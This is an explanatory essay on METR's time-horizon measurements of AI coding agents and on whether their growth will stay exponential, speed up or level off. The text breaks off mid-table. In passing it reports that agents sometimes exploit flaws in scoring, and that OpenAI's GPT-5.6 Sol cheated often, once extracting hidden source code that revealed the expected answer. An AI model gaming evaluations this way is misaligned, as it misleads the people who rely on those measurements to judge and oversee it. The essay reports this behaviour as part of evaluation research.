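# Will AI progress in software engineering continue at an exponential rate?

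## The claim, and how task completion becomes a growth curve

AI systems can now write, run and correct computer programs on their own, and the tasks they can complete have become much longer. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete tasks that take a human programmer about twelve hours. Lee (2026) gives both figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and adds that the second could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Researchers, forecasters and critics of the measurements disagree about whether growth will continue at this rate.

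Those measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies supply most of its money, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* likens METR's chart to Moore's Law, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore's observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. METR's chart shows repeated doubling in the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the newest systems. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos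 Preview to the chart that month, it noted in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours had become unreliable.

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model passes its commands to a computer and returns the output or error message. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a set limit. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models.

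Developers have improved their agents partly by using more *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, reports that training compute has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when the result passes a check. By October 2025 they were training every major general-purpose model this way to improve its reasoning, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Programming suits the technique because a computer can run the code to test whether it works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT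 Technology Review, contrasts this with choosing a new research direction, which nobody can check as quickly.

### What "exponential" asserts

People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". In this dispute it has a narrower meaning: the *doubling time*, the time in which the time horizon doubles, stays constant. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is D, then after a time T the horizon is

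H × 2^(T/D)

A horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months grows to 128 hours after one year and 1,024 hours after two, which is about six months of full-time human work. If it doubles every seven months instead, it grows to about 52 hours after one year and 172 after two, or roughly one month of work. Both are exponential, so accepting that growth is exponential doesn't settle how soon AI systems will finish month-long projects, and much of the argument is about the doubling time.

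The doubling time also affects a forecast far more than the exact horizon today. Kwa and colleagues calculated the effect of each for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one working month, which they count as 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If METR had overstated the horizon by a factor of two, the date would slip by only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

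*Faster-than-exponential growth* is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, which never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within that period. A constant doubling time of four months would instead give ten doublings, an increase of about a thousandfold. In the sense used by Kwa and colleagues, a system has an infinite horizon if it can do everything human experts can do, at the stated success rate and however long the job. It need not be capable of anything beyond that. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon's long-run growth will have to be faster than exponential on the way to it.

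An *S-curve* starts out nearly exponential and then slows towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it still grows at nine-tenths of its original rate. This makes the early part of an S-curve very hard to tell from an exponential, especially when the data are noisy. Kwa and colleagues considered it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from their data, which had no sign of one. METR adds that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

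METR fits an exponential because, in its 2025 paper, that curve matched the data closely with only two adjustable numbers, while a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date) both matched poorly. The data came from just 12 leading models, and the researchers judged that a more flexible curve would probably fit noise in the data. This is a good reason to use an exponential to summarize 2019 to 2025, but it is much weaker evidence against a gentle bend in either direction afterwards.

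### The tasks and the people who were timed on them

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. METR calls this first *task suite* TH1.

The largest group, 97 tasks, came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to 30 hours. In one of the easier tasks, the agent has to give a fact that anyone can look up on Wikipedia. In a task that takes people about 56 minutes, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement.

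RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, each of which METR rates at eight hours. In one, the agent gets a script that trains a language model and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

GPT-3, from 2020, failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so these two collections were no use for measuring old models. METR wrote 66 very short tasks to fill the gap, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), each a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds. A typical task is to choose, from four file names, the file that most probably contains a password. The staff wrote these questions without trying them on any model, so that they could not, even by accident, pick the ones that would make the trend look smooth.

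Every task in the suite comes with a program that scores the result. This makes thousands of test runs practical, but it also excludes most work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

METR then timed people on the tasks. For HCAST and RE-Bench it used paid professionals with about five years' experience on average, most from highly ranked universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR's own employees did the SWAA questions. Some of these take less than two seconds, and the ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, so the employees used a purpose-built web page. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts, or *human baselines*, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 HCAST tasks the researchers had no usable baseline and estimated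 the time themselves.

The length of an HCAST or SWAA task is the geometric mean of the times people took in its successful baselines. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.3. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times differ by ratios. A slow person may need four times as long as a quick one, and the geometric mean keeps the slowest person's time from dominating the result. For RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours, and METR instead recorded how good a result they reached.

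METR has since enlarged the suite. Version TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports the next round of results, TH2, for which METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

### From test runs to a time horizon

After timing people on the tasks, METR ran the agents on the same tasks. Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 paper; METR now makes six attempts. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If the scoring program returns a grade instead of a pass or fail, METR sets the passing threshold at human level, which on RE-Bench is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. METR staff also look for runs in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of solving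 the problem, and they correct those scores.

The result for one model is a cloud of points, one per task, with human time along the horizontal axis and the success rate up the vertical. Short tasks cluster near 100% and long ones near zero. METR draws a falling logistic curve through the cloud, in effect an S-curve on its side-street job of describing one model's results at one moment, with no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve. The formula is

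P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A fitting procedure chooses the h and b that best match the model's results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a dozen crossword puzzles, for example, don't dominate the fit. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

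Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty whether the task goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty. This is an assumption, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it doesn't hold between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6. The formula predicts the following.

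| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which P is 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal 1.386. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon of 5 hours. That makes it about a fifth as long, or about 1 hour.

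That factor is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but it can be much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The ratio is nearly 11, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. A curve this flat means that the model finishes some very long tasks but still fails a fair number of short ones. For anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, the 80% horizon matters more.

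### From horizons to a doubling time

In the last step, METR plots each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's announcement date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling covers the same distance, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two. On this axis, steady exponential growth is a straight line, faster-than-exponential growth curves upwards, and an S-curve flattens out. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

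Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. On the TH1.1 suite, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 320/60, or about 5.33, which is log₂(320/60), or about 2.42, doublings. The releases were 273 days apart, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

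A figure from two points is fragile, however. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 in that release ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet held at 60 minutes, the lower end would give a doubling time of about 182 days and the upper end about 76. The real uncertainty is smaller than this suggests, because the errors tend to go together: if the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks at some length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the ratio between two models changes less. For that reason METR has more confidence in the slope of its trend than in the horizon of any one model. The choice of period still matters a good deal. METR calculated 131 days per doubling for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, from the same TH1.1 results. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from these.)

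### What the number does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task took the human who did it for comparison, not how long the AI system works. According to METR, when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they look up less and often write in one pass what a person would write in several.

The system also cannot do everything a person can do in 12 hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, METR timed capable people who had never seen the project before, and someone who has maintained the same code for years may need only a fraction of the time. When METR gave outside contractors some real repair jobs from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long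 as the staff who maintained it, including 81 minutes on a job that took a staff member 5.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks that are very short and almost free of errors.

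A long task, as METR uses the term, is also hard to divide among people. An example is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

### Four views of what comes next

Those who expect steady exponential growth extend METR's straight line, which in the 2025 paper gave a projected horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Those who expect growth to speed up argue that AI systems will do more of the work of AI research, which will bring better systems sooner and shorten the doubling time. Those who expect it to level off argue that developers cannot keep multiplying training compute at the present pace, and that reinforcement learning may already have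 produced its easiest gains. Critics of the measure, including Witkin in *Against the METR graph* and Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that METR's tasks are too unlike everyday work for us to infer much from the curve about what AI systems can do there.

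## The case that growth will continue at a steady exponential rate

AI developers made major changes to how they build language models between 2019 and 2026, and the time horizon kept doubling. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of a text. For GPT-4 it added training on people's ratings of the model's answers, and for o1, in December 2024, it used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. That is nearly 12 doublings, and a single straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the data well.

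People who extrapolate the exponential trend put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to break. They argue that anyone who predicts a plateau in 2027, for example, should be able to name its cause and explain why none of the upheavals since 2019 had the same effect. That all exponentials eventually end doesn't show when this one will.

Moore's Law is the usual precedent. The Indian Express notes that it held for more than 50 years, during which chipmakers repeatedly replaced their manufacturing methods. But Moore had to revise the doubling time from one year to about two, so his example is much better evidence that growth will stay roughly exponential for a long time than that it will keep any particular doubling time.

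The trend doesn't depend on one company. In the summer of 2025, three developers released leading models within about a month of each other. On METR's original suite, xAI's Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had 114 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 138. If bad luck or bad management had stalled one of these companies, the trend would hardly have changed. It is much more vulnerable to a shortage that affects all of them, since they buy similar chips and use similar methods.

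### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table below lists values for the leading models since 2023. METR published the first four in January 2026, before its March correction. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's measurements stopped being reliable at that point, so the table treats this value as a minimum. The last value comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in the press.

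| Model | Announced | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
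| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one work week (40 hours) | – |

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on the longer TH2 tasks. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the update, METR found continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. The 40 hours in the table is a conversion of "about a work week", which is a round figure.

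Both press accounts give a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart. That is close to METR's rate for models since 2023 but shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

Neighbouring rows of the table are a poor guide to the pace of progress. The time horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 188 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and one every 62 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that progress became three times faster, because the uncertainty interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate alone spans almost four doublings. Such errors matter less over longer periods, and from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra the horizon doubled about 9.4 times in just under 42 months, or once every 4.4 months.

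OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is missing from the table for a different reason. METR (2026) began measuring it in June on the TH1.1 suite, but the result depended so heavily on how staff detected and scored cheating that it could have supported quite different claims about the trend. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

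### Does the trend survive other ways of measuring it?

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested in several ways whether the straight line was an accident of METR's choice of tasks or its calculations. Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon changed the doubling time from 207 days to 204. Changing the task weights or the fitting method also made little difference. They then dropped the very short SWAA questions, fitted a trend to the 2023–2025 models alone and extended it backwards. This trend agreed with the one measured since 2019, although growth in the later period was about 20% faster.

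"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also scores each HCAST and RE-Bench task for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work awkward, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works, and divides the tasks by score. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar pace on both, with no plateau on the messier group. If the growth appeared only because the tasks were tidy, models should have fallen further behind on the messier group over time.

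These checks use largely the same models and tasks, so they can show that METR's result doesn't depend on some small choice in the analysis, but not that a different collection of tasks would give the same answer. To test that, METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that other researchers built from repairs to large open-source programs such as Django and matplotlib. Growth was exponential there too, but much faster, with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own suite.

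Kwa and colleagues suspect that part of this gap comes from how the task times were estimated. The SWE-bench estimates are meant to reflect how long a maintainer would take, which may be especially far below an outsider's time on easy repairs. If the estimates for easy tasks are too short, the horizons of weak models are also too short, and the later rise looks steeper than it was. SWE-bench Verified therefore supports an exponential shape, but its 70-day doubling time is doubtful.

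METR has since applied its method outside software and found similar exponential trends, though with time horizons of very different lengths. This supports the case in one respect, because it suggests that the cause of exponential growth extends well beyond one set of programming problems.

The broadest comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. If the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, ECI scores should rise in a straight line. This is because each doubling of the horizon in METR's formula multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a fixed factor, and each extra ECI point does much the same for a given benchmark.

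The index has risen at a fairly even pace. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of a speed-up, because they cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

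Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall ECI, at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A forecast for software engineering that starts from the best overall model may therefore start slightly too low.

### One exponential or two?

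Extending the trend line requires choosing a slope, and METR's January 2026 figures include several. Each entry here is a doubling time in days, with a confidence interval where METR gives one.

| Models included | Original suite (TH1) | Enlarged suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196, using TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
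| since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend steeper, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Forecasts that use the 131-day figure therefore depend partly on which tasks METR included.

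The rest of the variation depends on the starting date, and especially on whether the trend includes 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a version from that November had 3.6. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had about 5, so the horizon barely changed in 14 months. Over the next 18 months it grew 64-fold, to the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings at about 93 days each. A trend that starts in 2024 covers only this rapid growth, while one that starts in 2019 averages it with everything earlier.

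It has become hard to defend reading this as a single exponential that slowed for a while and then recovered, though that was a reasonable view in early 2025. Even then, o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's level in March 2023, it would have been about 3.6 hours in September 2026. METR reported 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 11 times as long. Even if METR overstated that horizon by a factor of five, it is still more than twice what the old line implied. Using a later starting point, Ajeya Cotra calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run rate gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which is still less than half of what METR reported.

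A second possibility is that growth has been exponential throughout but switched to a faster rate around the start of 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure that METR's update produced later in 2026 with different tasks. A plausible explanation for the timing is that developers began to put serious effort into reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024.

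Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this explanation. It found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. It found none on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setting that developers have not recently targeted with reinforcement learning. Epoch notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

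There is a statistical trap in the two-exponential account. People chose 2024 as the joint after seeing the data, and the best-looking joint will always make the two slopes seem more different than they are. METR's first estimate of a faster rate since 2024 rested on only six models. The models of 2026 are a better test, because nobody had seen them when METR published its January table. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, the three doubling times from the enlarged suite imply these horizons for September 2026:

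| Doubling time | Implied horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 14.5 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 48 hours |

The reported 40 hours falls between the last two, closer to the fastest. It is based on a rounded value and a new suite, so it isn't precise enough to tell whether the current doubling time is 90 days or 120, but it makes a return to the old seven-month pace over this period look unlikely.

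The remaining possibility is that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If so, it should be shorter in late 2026 than the 89 days METR had found for 2024 and 2025, but the November figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The change of suite could conceal a modest acceleration, but the published numbers give no reason to assume one. At present, two periods of exponential growth, each at a steady rate, describe the record best. This version of the steady-growth view deserves the most weight, though it means accepting that the rate can change and did so quite recently.

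### From a work week to a work year

Suppose the horizon stood at 40 hours in September 2026. A full-time job comes to about 2,000 hours a year, which is 50 times as much. The number of doublings required is

log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6

At 3.6 months each, these take about 20 months. At seven months each, they take about 40. The same calculation works for other goals.

| Goal | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
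|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours), 50% success | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One work year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 5.6 | May 2028 | end of 2029 |
| One work year, 80% success | 8.0 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for typical models in the 2025 paper. The starting point is then 8 hours, which adds 2.3 doublings. Requiring 80% reliability therefore delays the date by about 8 months on the fast schedule and 16 on the slow one. If GPT-6 Astra's true 50% horizon is 20 hours, every date moves back by one doubling time.

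A month-long horizon now looks closer than it did in the 2025 paper, where the earliest projected date was mid-2028. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a 40-hour horizon grows to 167 hours, about a month of work, by late 2027.

A crude rule can estimate how likely a trend is to last another 20 or 40 months. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's lifetime, a trend that has lasted for a time T will last at least a further time t with probability T / (T + t). Counted from GPT-2 in 2019, the trend is about 7.6 years old, and the slow rate must hold for another 40 months, to which the rule gives a probability of about 70%. Counted from the start of 2024, the trend is about 2.7 years old, and the fast rate must hold for another 20 months, to which the rule gives about 61%. Both estimates are unreliable because the rule ignores everything known about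 AI. But the faster forecast has a shorter record behind it, and the trend since 2019 supports exponential growth in general while lending little support to a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### What has to keep growing

The extrapolation is more convincing if there is a mechanism behind it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents seem to fail more because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the skill for a single step. The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined fit this explanation. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

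A simple model shows how this could produce steady doubling. Suppose that for every hour of human work in a task, an agent has the same small chance λ of making an error from which it can't recover. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

P(success) = exp(−λt)

If an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate λ, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 0.693 / λ. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, whether it starts at one minute or one week. If developers cut the error rate by a constant percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially. An agent with a 40-hour horizon makes a fatal error about once in 58 hours of human-equivalent work, and one with a 2,000-hour horizon about once in 2,900 hours.

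The model is too simple to be quite right. It implies that the 80% horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while METR found it to be four to six times shorter, probably because agents nearly always fail some tasks and nearly always pass others. The model still explains why doublings need not become harder just because the tasks have become long. For the projection to hold, the rate of fatal errors must fall another 50-fold.

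Whether developers can deliver that depends on the things that produced the earlier cuts, and here the argument relies on an assumption that the curve itself cannot test. Training compute grew at least 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to the models of early 2025, or about 13 doublings, while the horizon doubled nearly 12 times. If the same exchange rate held, getting from a work week to a work year would take roughly 85 times as much training compute. At the past rate of growth in compute, that would take about three years, which is close to the slow schedule. (The exchange rate also includes all the improvements in methods over those years, so it assumes that these continue too.)

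The fast schedule requires something to grow faster than compute did from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 the obvious candidate has been reinforcement learning, which developers could expand rapidly because they had spent so little on it before. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. METR's November 2026 figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, does not yet show this slowdown.

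## The case that growth will speed up

The published figures don't yet show the doubling time shrinking, so people who expect faster-than-exponential growth rely on three arguments about future progress, each of which could be right even if the other two are wrong. The first is about what a human-level time horizon means, the second is about the skills that long tasks require, and the third is about using AI systems to do AI research.

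### An unlimited horizon

As Kwa and colleagues point out, a system that could do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon. Its success rate would never fall to 50%, however long the tasks. An exponential curve gives a finite horizon on every date, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before anyone built such a system.

This argument is valid but doesn't establish when growth would steepen. A 40-hour horizon would reach about 82,000 hours, roughly a 40-year career, after 11 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around the start of 2030. Growth could stay exponential until then and steepen only afterwards, when the difference would hardly matter for software engineering. The horizon could also jump from one model to the next, with no gradual bend beforehand for forecasters to extrapolate.

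It's also unclear that a system as good as METR's human testers would have an infinite horizon. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, the paid professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, partly because METR encouraged them to drop tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. If people succeed less often as tasks get longer, a system that matches them also has a finite 50% horizon. The argument only holds for a system that can match whichever expert can do each task, a much higher standard.

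### Whether long tasks need new skills

An agent that can do one-minute tasks has to learn to plan, use tools, test its work and recover from mistakes before it can do one-hour tasks. Going from week-long to month-long tasks may require little more than doing the same things more reliably. If each doubling of task length requires less new skill than the previous one, the doublings will come faster and faster as skill steadily improves.

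The earlier model of fatal errors shows how this might work. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour of human-equivalent work and repairs a share r of its mistakes. Fatal errors then occur at a rate of 1 − r per hour, and the 50% horizon is 0.693 / (1 − r) hours.

| Share of mistakes repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 hours |
| 60% | 1.7 hours |
| 70% | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.5 hours |
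| 90% | 6.9 hours |
| 100% | unlimited |

If the share rises by ten percentage points a year, the horizon grows by 25% in the first year and doubles in the fourth. In the fifth year it becomes infinite, even though the underlying skill has improved at a constant pace.

But the last ten points may be much harder to gain than the first ten, since the remaining mistakes are probably the hardest to notice. If developers instead halve the share of unrepaired mistakes each year, growth is exactly exponential rather than faster. The roughly exponential record so far favors this second description of progress.

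There is some evidence that agents fail long tasks because of weaknesses that developers could fix for tasks of all lengths at once. Kwa and colleagues found that o1 gave up too early in 16 of the 32 failed runs they examined. An agent that learns to persist should do better on both week-long and month-long tasks.

Dividing the work among agents could also help AI complete longer projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that AI agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and project management than a human team would. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time for one person. Cotra thinks the two measures have been very similar for METR's tasks, which run up to perhaps 20 hours, but could diverge rapidly for longer ones. If a team could finish a one-year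 solo project in a month, the project may be much easier for a group of agents than its solo length suggests.

The main objection is that long tasks can require abilities that short tasks barely test. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because that is about when new employees begin to finish learning their jobs and produce value. A week-long task with complete written instructions doesn't require an agent to learn how a company works or what its colleagues really want. Longer tasks in METR's suite also tend to be messier, and among tasks of the same length, the success rate falls by about 8 percentage points for each additional point on the 16-point messiness scale. No task in the 2025 suite scores above 8, but the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

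The data don't yet show which of these positions is right. Kwa and colleagues considered a *double exponential*, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. With some parameter values, it is almost identical to an ordinary exponential, so past data can't rule it out.

### The research feedback loop

Developers improve AI models by writing training code, running experiments and keeping the changes that work. Coding agents now do part of this work. If these agents help produce a better model, that model can do more of the work on its successor, which then arrives sooner. People call this the *research feedback loop*.

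Economists use a simple equation for research of this kind:

growth rate of A = δ × L^a × A^(−b)

A is the level of AI software, or roughly the amount of useful work a given computer can do with it. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent a measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Researchers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

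With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays constant while A rises, so the growth rate falls. Companies have avoided this by hiring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022.

Now suppose AI systems do the research, so that L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives

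growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

If AI systems get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If the two rates are equal, growth is exponential. If ideas get harder to find faster than the systems improve, progress slows down even though AI systems do all the research.

The ratio a/b is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once, so the loop accelerates if the ratio is above one. Tadepalli lists four central estimates from earlier work: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above one. All four come from periods when people did nearly all the research, but AIs doing research may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

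Even if AI helps build better AI, the doubling time would not necessarily shorten. Past growth relied on rapid increases in staff and computing power. If companies can no longer expand these at the same rate, AI labor will have to make up the difference before it can speed up progress.

### What happens if each doubling is 10% quicker

The feedback loop can produce the pattern in the earlier example, where the first doubling takes four months and each later one 10% less. In the equation this means that a exceeds b by about 0.15, because every doubling has to multiply the growth rate by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and 2^0.15 is about 1.11. If the time horizon doubles whenever software does, n doublings take

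4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

| Doublings | Each 10% quicker | Constant four months |
|---|---|---|
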